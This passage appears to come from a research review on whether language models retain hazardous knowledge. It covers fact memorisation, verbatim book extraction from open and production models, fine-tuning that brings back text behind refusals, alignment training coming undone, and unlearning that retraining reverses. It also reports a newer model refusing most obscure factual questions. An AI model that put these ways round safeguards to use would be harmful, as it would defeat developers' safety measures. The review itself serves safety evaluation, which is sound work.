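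Other tests from 2026 found similar results. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a somewhat looser link between size and performance (R² = 0.79) across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse, which suggests training data or methods also matter. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts for which reliable sources give more than one answer. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled all documented answers 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for the best model with more than a trillion.

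A model can also score low on facts it has stored if it refuses to answer. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the older one refused 15%. Li thinks the newer model may well know many of the same facts, although the test can't show whether it does.

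### Famous subjects and rare facts

For a model to store a fact, that specific fact has to be common, and even a famous subject can have obscure details. Li compared questions that ask for a thing's name with questions that ask when it was founded or opened. For things with articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years. For things with articles in 16 or more, they got 73% of the names and 47% of the years. Every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but few give the year it opened.

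Frequency only partly predicts which facts a model stores. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models gained and lost between checkpoints during pretraining. The models learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times in the interval, and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. When a fact appears and how the text refers to its subject may explain some of this. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), which studied continued pretraining on new documents, found that frequency was the strongest predictor of whether models picked up updated facts. None of the models ever learned the facts about several of the rarest subjects.

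Average prediction error mostly reflects common facts, so developers can easily overlook what happens to rare ones. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) examined pretraining with 4-bit numbers (FP4), which delays the learning of rare facts. On invented data, the low-precision model almost matched its comparison model on facts that appeared 32 times or more, but its recall was 11 to 12 percentage points lower on facts that appeared two to four times. The gap in prediction error was 0.32 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 nats when facts were weighted by frequency.

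### Hazardous knowledge

None of these experiments used hazardous material, so we can only infer how their results apply to it. Any large model trained on ordinary web text has almost certainly stored textbook science, such as how viruses enter cells and how common poisons act, because these facts appear in so many textbooks, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. But many models may never have stored a small adjustment to a laboratory procedure that only one or two papers mention, even if the pathogen it concerns is famous.

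It would be risky to rely on rarity to keep hazardous details out of a model. If the threshold keeps falling as models grow, a larger successor trained on the same text could learn a detail that the smaller model didn't. Developers can also push rare facts over the threshold unintentionally. Gu and colleagues note that developers often rephrase knowledge-rich sources several times to help models learn them. A developer who did this with biology papers to improve a model's science would also increase its exposure to any hazardous details in them. Since models sometimes learn facts that appear only a few times in their training data, rarity can't guarantee that any particular detail is missing.

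A model's failure to answer a question about a specialist detail after unlearning is evidence of an effect only if the model could answer it before. Otherwise, the model may never have stored the detail.

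## What do extraction studies show about knowledge a model does not volunteer?

A model that fails to answer a question may never have stored the answer, or it may have stored the answer but not produced it when asked that way. Researchers who study copyright and privacy face the same problem with training text. They usually test for stored text by extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce a passage too long to match by chance. Success shows that the text is in the weights, but failure is only weak evidence that it is absent.

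### Why long passages are evidence

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 words of English. The prompt doesn't contain those words, so the model must either have stored them or be able to predict them from what it knows about language in general. Prediction becomes less plausible with every extra token, because the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

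p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

A model that gives the right token a probability of 90% at every step will reproduce a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. This is a strict threshold because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. They calculate the chance directly from the model's predictions, so they don't need to make thousands of attempts.

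Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often extraction tests with shorter passages produce false positives. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model can't have memorized the later entries, so correctly completing a passage from one is a false positive. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the earlier passages and 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorization. With 50 tokens, it completed only 0.74% of the earlier passages and a single later one, which turned out to overlap with the training data after all.

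Even a long match is not enough to show memorization if the prompt gives the text away. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it has seen the sentence before. One less obvious version of this mistake appeared in 2024, when Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a search could find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues searched Llama 2 13B and found such a prompt for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

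Their remedy is to run the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen, and to count only scores above those for the unseen text. This serves much the same purpose as a comparison with a model that was never exposed to the original text.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a model can complete a passage its training data does not contain. Whether the data "contains" a passage depends on how long a run of tokens the two must share, and the paper varies that length. Morris and colleagues expressed a similar doubt about extraction after their experiments on web text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that supposedly unseen passages often have near-duplicates in the training data, and that a matched comparison already accounts for whatever a model can predict. The objection is a good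 reason to distrust short or formulaic matches, but it has little force against long runs of distinctive prose.

### Why a failure proves little

A model can store a passage and still be extremely unlikely to produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues showed this with Llama 3.1 70B and four books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train its Llama models. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any 50-token stretch of the newer book, excluding quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

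The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the passage takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would last nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. But that probability still requires an average of 38% per token over 50 tokens, and no passage in the newer books' own prose scored higher. Each threshold depends on a single comparison book, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 still left 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* above it. For *Killer Instinct*, another of the four books, the method found almost nothing.

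The result also depends on how much context the model gets. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with a lead-in of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A 2025 novel stayed at 0%, apart from its copyright notice, at every length they tried, so the longer lead-in did not simply make the prose easier to guess.

### Books in open-weight models

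These figures come from a much larger study, in which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They chose 100 books at random. The other 100 included books by authors suing Meta, as well as popular and obscure titles. For each book, they tested a new 100-token passage every 10 characters to see where in the book a model's memory was strong.

They also ran the procedure on cases where it should find nothing. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, produced only text that is widespread online, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The Llama models produced only boilerplate and popular quotations from four books published in 2025.

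Most models had memorized very little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract from three models, all trained on Books3, counting only passages with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
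| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Size explains only part of the difference between models. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but had memorized much less of *Harry Potter*, and newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. Models from different developers also varied. At the 0.1% threshold, the researchers could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B. (The developers of the last two have not disclosed whether they used Books3.)

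Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires a copy of the book, because the prompt for each piece comes from its text. To test whether extraction could work without a copy, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that is not typical of the other books.

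### Production models

Companies that serve models through an interface add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether long passages could still be extracted from four models available in mid-2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tried thirteen older books, plus a new novel as a control, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

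Researchers extracted text from all four models, recovering between 4.0% and 95.8% of *Harry Potter*. They recovered four entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still in copyright. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, and none of the control novel was recovered. Two of the models produced text without any attempt to get around their safeguards.

Ahmed and colleagues call their results a loose lower bound on what the models had memorized. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter in the main experiment, but a more intensive procedure recovered more text. The study covered only fourteen books, too few to estimate how common such memorization is. The results also don't support ranking the models, because the researchers used different settings for each.

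### Does fine-tuning bring the text back?

Refusals often come from safety fine-tuning, so further fine-tuning might undo them. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that it does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that, in tests on 81 books by 47 authors, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, and never more than 26 words in a row.

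Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because the pretraining data almost certainly included Woolf's novels, so training on them again restored the models' access to text they had stored.

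In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the headline figure rests on an invalid measure. (Cooper is also an author of the three extraction studies described above.) The measure counts a word of the book as recalled if it belongs to any run of five words that also appears in the model's output. The model gets 100 attempts at each excerpt, and a match anywhere in the book counts. A phrase like "two cups on the table" would count, although any fluent writer might produce it. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported figure was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was supposed to reproduce.

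Cooper also suspects that the prompts reveal some of the text the models are supposed to recall. The summaries are about half as long as the excerpts and follow the same order. Liu and colleagues discard any five-word run that also appears in the summary, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from names and phrases scattered through the summary. Cooper faults the paper for not running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would be the right control. Even after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result Liu and colleagues had described as near zero.

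Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text that nobody has found yet.

A different version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks the matches down by length, which answers part of Cooper's note, though the paper does not mention it. When the models had to reproduce books by authors outside the fine-tuning data, 77% of the words counted as recalled were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. Average coverage in these tests was 48.5%, so the long runs account for roughly 3% of a typical book. For some books, though, much of the claim holds under a stricter standard. In the tests of GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *Twilight*.

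This version also estimates how many matches occur by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared books with text that the models had written for unrelated books, the average score was 11.1%, so coincidence can't explain most of the coverage. This comparison doesn't test for leakage, because a summary of one book can't leak the text of another. They also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match, so leakage is unlikely to explain the long matches, but this is weak evidence about the five-word ones. Neither check replaces a test on books that the models can't have seen.

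The figure of 85–90% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of a book a model can recall. The evidence that fine-tuning can recover some hidden text is much stronger. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released as both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. By their measure, the base model reproduced up to 92% of a book. The instruction-tuned version reproduced 10.5% to 24.5%, and 49.7% to 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels. Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on novels might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into book-like prose. This could account for some of the recovery, but not for verbatim runs of several hundred words. The models must have stored those passages before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data did not include the books.

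### How a full book fits in a model that cannot hold its training data

A model can memorize an entire book even though it has room for only a tiny part of its training data. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 77,000 words, or slightly more than 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying each token takes 17 bits, and the whole book takes less than 2 million bits without compression. If a model with 70 billion parameters can store 2 bits in each, it has room for 140 billion bits, about 70,000 times what the book needs.

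Average extraction rates can be misleading. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Repetition probably has a large effect on which texts a model memorizes, as it does for facts. Popular books are more likely to have passages copied across the web, and Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and its average coverage.

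### From novels to hazardous know-how

Novels are convenient for these experiments because anyone can check the output against the original word for word, but dangerous knowledge doesn't depend on exact wording. Ahmed and colleagues scored GPT-4.1 at 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output still kept much of a scene in which a pale figure emerges from the trees and a young knight faces it with his sword. A test for verbatim text can likewise miss a reworded laboratory procedure, even though it could be just as useful to an attacker as the original.

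Exact recall may also overstate what a model can do. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored biographies that always had the same wording, but could hardly answer questions about them. Similarly, a model might recite the methods section of a paper without being able to adapt the method to different equipment. The recitation could still help a person who knows how to use it.

Many hazardous details, such as a temperature or the name of a reagent, are also only a few tokens long, which is too short for extraction alone to test. Researchers need to compare the model with one that was never exposed to those details, or compare the details with similar ones that the model can't have seen.

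The books that models remember best are also a poor guide to rare technical material. A procedure that appears in one specialist paper is probably more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*. But for both kinds of knowledge, a failed test does not show that the knowledge is absent. Someone who tested only the original GPT-4o on these novels would have found no match longer than 26 words, and could easily have concluded that the model did not contain the books.

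## How much information does safety fine-tuning change?

Fine-tuning on one author's novels brought back long passages by other writers. The weights already held those passages, so the fine-tuning only had to restore access to them, which may take very little information. Safety fine-tuning is meant to restrict access, but if it also changes very little information compared with what pretraining stored, it seems unlikely to have erased much. Testing this requires a way to count the bits in an update.

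### The shortest program for a task

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that later training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make it precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task as a source of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, such as school mathematics problems marked right or wrong. The complexity of a task T at a score δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to interpret English, plan the steps and calculate.

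Now suppose the program can also use the weights θ of a trained model. The length of the shortest program is then C(T_δ | θ), which may be far smaller. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If the shortest program for a task took a billion bits without access to the model and 10,000 with it, the model would hold 999,990,000 bits about the task. The difference can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the weights, give or take a constant, because a program without access to the model could include that description. This measure describes a single trained model, whereas Deeb and Roger's I is an average over worlds in which a fact could have come out differently.

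No procedure can compute these lengths in general, since someone might always find a shorter program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many short programs and reported the best, which gives an upper limit on C(T_δ | θ). Each program contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or the weights of a small adapter. Python and its libraries did not count toward a program's length. The researchers had no good way to estimate C(T_δ), so they never calculated the difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) for any task.

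### What a few kilobytes can do

The experiments used three pretrained models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Much of that length is probably code, because in the programs that use prompts with examples, the script takes up 3,704 bits. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, raised the score to 78.4%.

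The other two tasks were translating English into French and following simple formatting instructions. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. All three models needed slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on following instructions.

A few hundred bytes can't teach a model arithmetic or French, so these abilities must have been almost entirely in the weights already. The same would apply to facts. At 47.6 bits per person, a 4,358-bit program can hold the attributes of at most 91 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. If a program that short got a model to describe thousands of them correctly, most of the facts would have to come from the model. But none of the three tasks was hazardous. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to unsafe tasks when judging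 open-weight releases, but leave this to future work.

They also compared models before and after post-training, meaning all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best mathematics score, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights at 16 bits each. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved either model's score. This may be partly because the post-training data included training examples for both tasks in the comparison. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

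These results show how little information is enough to change a model's behaviour, but they don't show how much a real post-training run changes. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion tokens for post-training, or about 150 gigabytes by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' estimate, compared with 32 terabytes for pretraining. A short program might reproduce most of the run's effect on a particular task, even though the run also changed many other things.

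The size of the change in the weights is also a poor guide to how much information fine-tuning adds. Earlier work compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The largest training set in these experiments takes up only about 30 million bits. A program containing that data could repeat the training and reproduce the fine-tuned model from the pretrained one, so fine-tuning can't have added much more than 30 million bits, however many weights it changed.

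A short program can also be hard to find, and the measure includes only the program's length, not the difficulty of the search. A random 20-digit combination carries only 66 bits, but no one could guess it by trial and error. By this measure, a successful unlearning method would make the shortest program for a hazardous task as long as it is for a model never exposed to the hazardous knowledge. A method that only made the short program harder to find would suppress the knowledge without removing it.

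### How much a small adapter can hold

The shortest program tells us how little information an update needs. Adapter experiments measure how much it can carry. The most common type of adapter, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (a / r) · B · A,

where B and A are thin matrices, a is a fixed scale and r is the rank, which sets how thin they are. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 131,072 between them, and only these change in training.

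Tan and colleagues measured adapter capacity by training adapters on random strings, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole networks. The table shows their results on a network of 2.2 million parameters after the longest training runs.

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
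| Adapter on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

How much information an adapter can hold depends on where it is placed as well as on its size. With almost the same number of parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward layers held 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, a larger pretrained model, the ratio was more than four. One possible reason is that a feed-forward adapter directly changes the network's activations at a position in the text, while an attention adapter changes them through averages over earlier positions.

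Pretraining the frozen network didn't give the adapter more room for arbitrary data. An adapter on a randomly initialised network at first held only 0.71 bits per parameter, because that network couldn't make confident predictions. When Tan and colleagues also trained one extra number that scaled the network's outputs, the figure rose to 3.23. With the same change, an adapter on a pretrained network held 2.96.

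Even a small fine-tuning update can hold more information than a model's hazardous knowledge takes up. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. That is about 0.6% of the 14 billion bits that the whole network could hold at the same rate, but nearly 17 times the roughly 4.8 million bits needed for the 100,000 hypothetical hazardous facts considered earlier.

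### Supervised and reinforcement learning

Most fine-tuning uses very little of this space for its training examples. Tan and colleagues trained the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to each question. Both approaches raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%.

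The information the adapter had stored about the training examples themselves was measured by comparing how well it compressed their answers with how well it compressed the answers to 2,000 additions it had not trained on. Learning to add should improve compression of both sets equally, so a gap between them suggests information specific to the examples. Subtracting the same gap for adapters trained on a different set of additions corrected for any slight difference in difficulty between the two sets. Supervised training left about 193 bits of information specific to the examples, and reinforcement learning left about 57. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could store more than 4 million bits.

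The difference was much larger for facts that the model couldn't work out. Tan and colleagues planted secrets, such as a random two-digit code assigned to a fictitious user, among ordinary questions. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored no information from either kind. When a two-digit secret appeared 64 times in the data, the model answered the question 1,536 times during training and was correct at most ten times. It never produced a correct eight-digit number, so there was nothing to reward.

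The secrets show why reinforcement learning is a poor way to put new facts into a model. The same limit may apply to removing facts. Once a model stops giving a hazardous answer during training, reinforcement learning has no more samples of that answer to penalise, so it can then affect the stored fact only indirectly. Tan and colleagues didn't test removal. Their tasks were artificial, and they compared the two kinds of training on a single small model.

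### Why alignment training comes undone

If fine-tuning adds little and leaves most of the pretrained model in place, later training might easily reverse it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this follows from compression. (Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, and safety fine-tuning is one form of it.)

They treat a model as a code that has to compress its pretraining data, its alignment data and any later fine-tuning data together. They draw each dataset as a tree in which every path spells out a response in zeros and ones, and each branch has a weight equal to the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size can capture the tree only to a certain depth. When several datasets share one model, the weight of a branch is an average in proportion to their sizes:

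p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where the subscripts stand for pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning. Since n₁ is enormous, the average stays close to p₁. A little new data hardly affects how well the code suits the pretraining text, but it can noticeably affect how well the code suits the alignment data. Under their assumptions, the fit to the alignment data changes faster by a factor of roughly n₁/n₂. For SmolLM3, with 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion of post-training, this factor would be about 213.

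Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one stretches less. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

They tested it in two ways. First, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on the responses of another. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, training loss was lower when moving a model back towards its earlier state than when moving it forward. Some gaps were very small (0.1719 against 0.1721) and others substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). However, the two directions used different target texts, so part of the difference could be because the earlier versions' responses were easier to predict.

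Second, they trained models to write positive film reviews or safe replies, then fine-tuned them on a smaller amount of the opposite. Models with more of the first kind of training started out better but got worse faster, and the decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Peking University's project page for the paper reports the same pattern with several alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

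### Problems with the compression account

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The theorem assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses account for most of the data. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also pools all the data, so the order of training has no effect. Lu and colleagues' experiment with book authors showed that order can matter a great deal in real training.

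The theorem also has two versions. In the paper, additional data worsens the model's fit to both the pretraining and the alignment data. On the project page, it improves the fit to the pretraining data and worsens the fit to the alignment data. The second version assumes that the pretraining data already contains text like the alignment data and like the later fine-tuning data. In both versions, the fit to the alignment data changes much faster than the fit to the pretraining data.

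The spring comparison doesn't obviously fit the second experiment either. If more data makes a stiffer spring, models with more alignment training should change less when someone trains them the other way, but they changed faster. Ji and colleagues explain this by the models' greater distance from the pretrained state, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the ratio of dataset sizes.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation, in which the size of the pretraining data plays no direct part. They follow S, the probability that a model gives a safe reply, and divide the effect of each training step into a pull from the new data and a rebound that depends only on the model's current state. In the simplest case, the rebound is proportional to

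−S · Σ pᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σ qⱼ²,

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token when the reply is going to be safe, and the qⱼ are the same for unsafe replies. If S is high, the first term dominates and pushes it down. The sums of squares measure how narrow the replies are. If every safe reply begins with the same word, the first sum is 1 at that position, and if safe replies begin with ten equally likely words, it is 0.1. The formula therefore predicts that models trained on stock refusals will lose their safety training faster.

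Huang and colleagues found this pattern in two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Versions trained on less varied safety data became unsafe faster, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. They couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so they describe their results as consistent with the theory. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also suggests that the amount of data isn't the only factor. It found that the examples that most strongly contradict an aligned model's predictions do the most to reverse its training.

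Another of Huang and colleagues' results is harder to explain by a pull towards pretraining alone. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to be safe, then trained it to be less safe until it behaved as it had at the start. It still gave the safety data a higher probability than the original model did, and the difference was larger after longer safety training. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 in the original model and −1.04 in the model that had received the most safety training before the reversal. Models that had received more safety training also became safe again faster. Fine-tuning can therefore hide the effects of earlier fine-tuning without removing them, just as it can hide the effects of pretraining.

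Further fine-tuning doesn't always reverse alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no sign of elasticity when models that had received alignment data during pretraining went through further harmless fine-tuning. This counts against elasticity as a universal rule, but it fits the broader view that what models learn in pretraining is hard to undo.

All of this work is about behaviour, such as tone or willingness to answer, and doesn't directly measure whether a model retains facts after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also limit their theory to what a model learns in fine-tuning, but models learn most hazardous knowledge in pretraining.

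### Can a small update remove anything?

An update of a few kilobytes or megabytes can remove knowledge from a store of billions of bits, because the size of an update limits how much information it can add but not how much it can destroy. An update that takes b bits to describe can add at most about b bits to the weights. But "set every weight to zero" is a very short instruction, and it destroys everything the model knows. Restoring the old weights would take as much information as the model held.

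Adapters are a partial exception, because anyone who has the adapter can subtract it again. If Δ is the change that it makes to the weights, then, ignoring rounding,

C(T_δ | θ + Δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + length(Δ) + a constant.

An adapter can't lengthen the shortest program for a hazardous task by much more than the adapter's own length. An adapter with 40 million parameters stored at 16 bits each is 640 million bits long, more than 130 times the size of the hypothetical hazardous facts, so this limit is far too high to rule out removal.

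Targeting a small part of the network also doesn't take too much information. Picking out one weight among 7 billion takes about 33 bits, so a list of 100,000 weights would need at most 3.3 million bits. It is uncertain whether hazardous knowledge sits in a part of the network that an update could damage without harming the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison with a safe that has several combination locks suggests that it may not in a nearly full network.

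Even if such a part exists, ordinary safety fine-tuning does little to target it. A wrapper is enough to make the model refuse. Once the model refuses reliably, its prediction error on the safety data is low, so there is little pressure to change anything else. This is a better reason to expect the knowledge to survive than the small size of the update. It applies less to unlearning methods, which train directly against the hazardous text and could damage the knowledge more with the same number of bits.

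## How much comes back after unlearning?

In most tests on knowledge from pretraining, further training restores most of the accuracy that unlearning removes. The main exceptions are some facts that researchers had just added by fine-tuning, and a few 2026 methods designed to withstand retraining.

### What unlearning changes in a model

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse. It doesn't single out the facts in the text, so the model also gets worse at predicting the common words and general biology around a hazardous detail. Prediction error has no upper limit, so nothing in the method tells it to stop, and it can wreck a model. Gradient difference, whose formula appeared earlier, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits it in another way, by minimising the average over the forget set of

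−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π / π₀)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to a text, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once π is far below π₀, the expression is close to zero and the model gains almost nothing by lowering π further.

RMU works on a model's internal activations instead of its predictions. When the model reads a token t of hazardous text, a chosen layer produces a list of numbers, h(t). RMU fixes a random direction u and a length c, then trains the model to minimise

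‖h(t) − c · u‖²

over all the tokens. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the hazardous text was about. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. The model can satisfy both terms by scrambling the signal at one layer, even if other layers still store the facts.

Some direct evidence suggests that unlearning leaves much of the model unchanged. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found that they hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers. They differed mainly in the later layers, which are closer to the choice of words. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept pictures as well as text. After RMU, the accuracy of one of them, LLaVA 1.5 7B, fell from 74.9% to 4.5% on classification questions that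 came with a picture of the subject. On text-only questions it fell only from 79.9% to 74.1%, so most of the knowledge was still available without any retraining.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining an unlearned model on the facts it was supposed to forget may simply teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They split a set of independent facts at random into two parts, T and V, unlearn both, retrain the model on T, and test it on V. Learning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

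They used four datasets:

- **Years** contains major events of the twentieth century and when they happened.
- **MMLU** is a general exam-style benchmark. They grouped its subjects into ten areas with little in common, and used whole areas for T, V and the retain set.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is a reduced version of the biology and cyber security questions in WMDP. They removed questions that tested skills or resembled each other too closely, which left 785 out of 3,260.
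- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these in advance, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on incorrect answers. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but tested them with multiple-choice questions, so that the model couldn't pass by forgetting only one format. For the main results, they allowed each method to cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the retain set. They then calculated

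recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T.

Dividing by the retrained original matters because practice with the question format could improve any model's score.

For the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The need to protect other knowledge doesn't seem to explain these high rates. When the researchers applied RMU to Years so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

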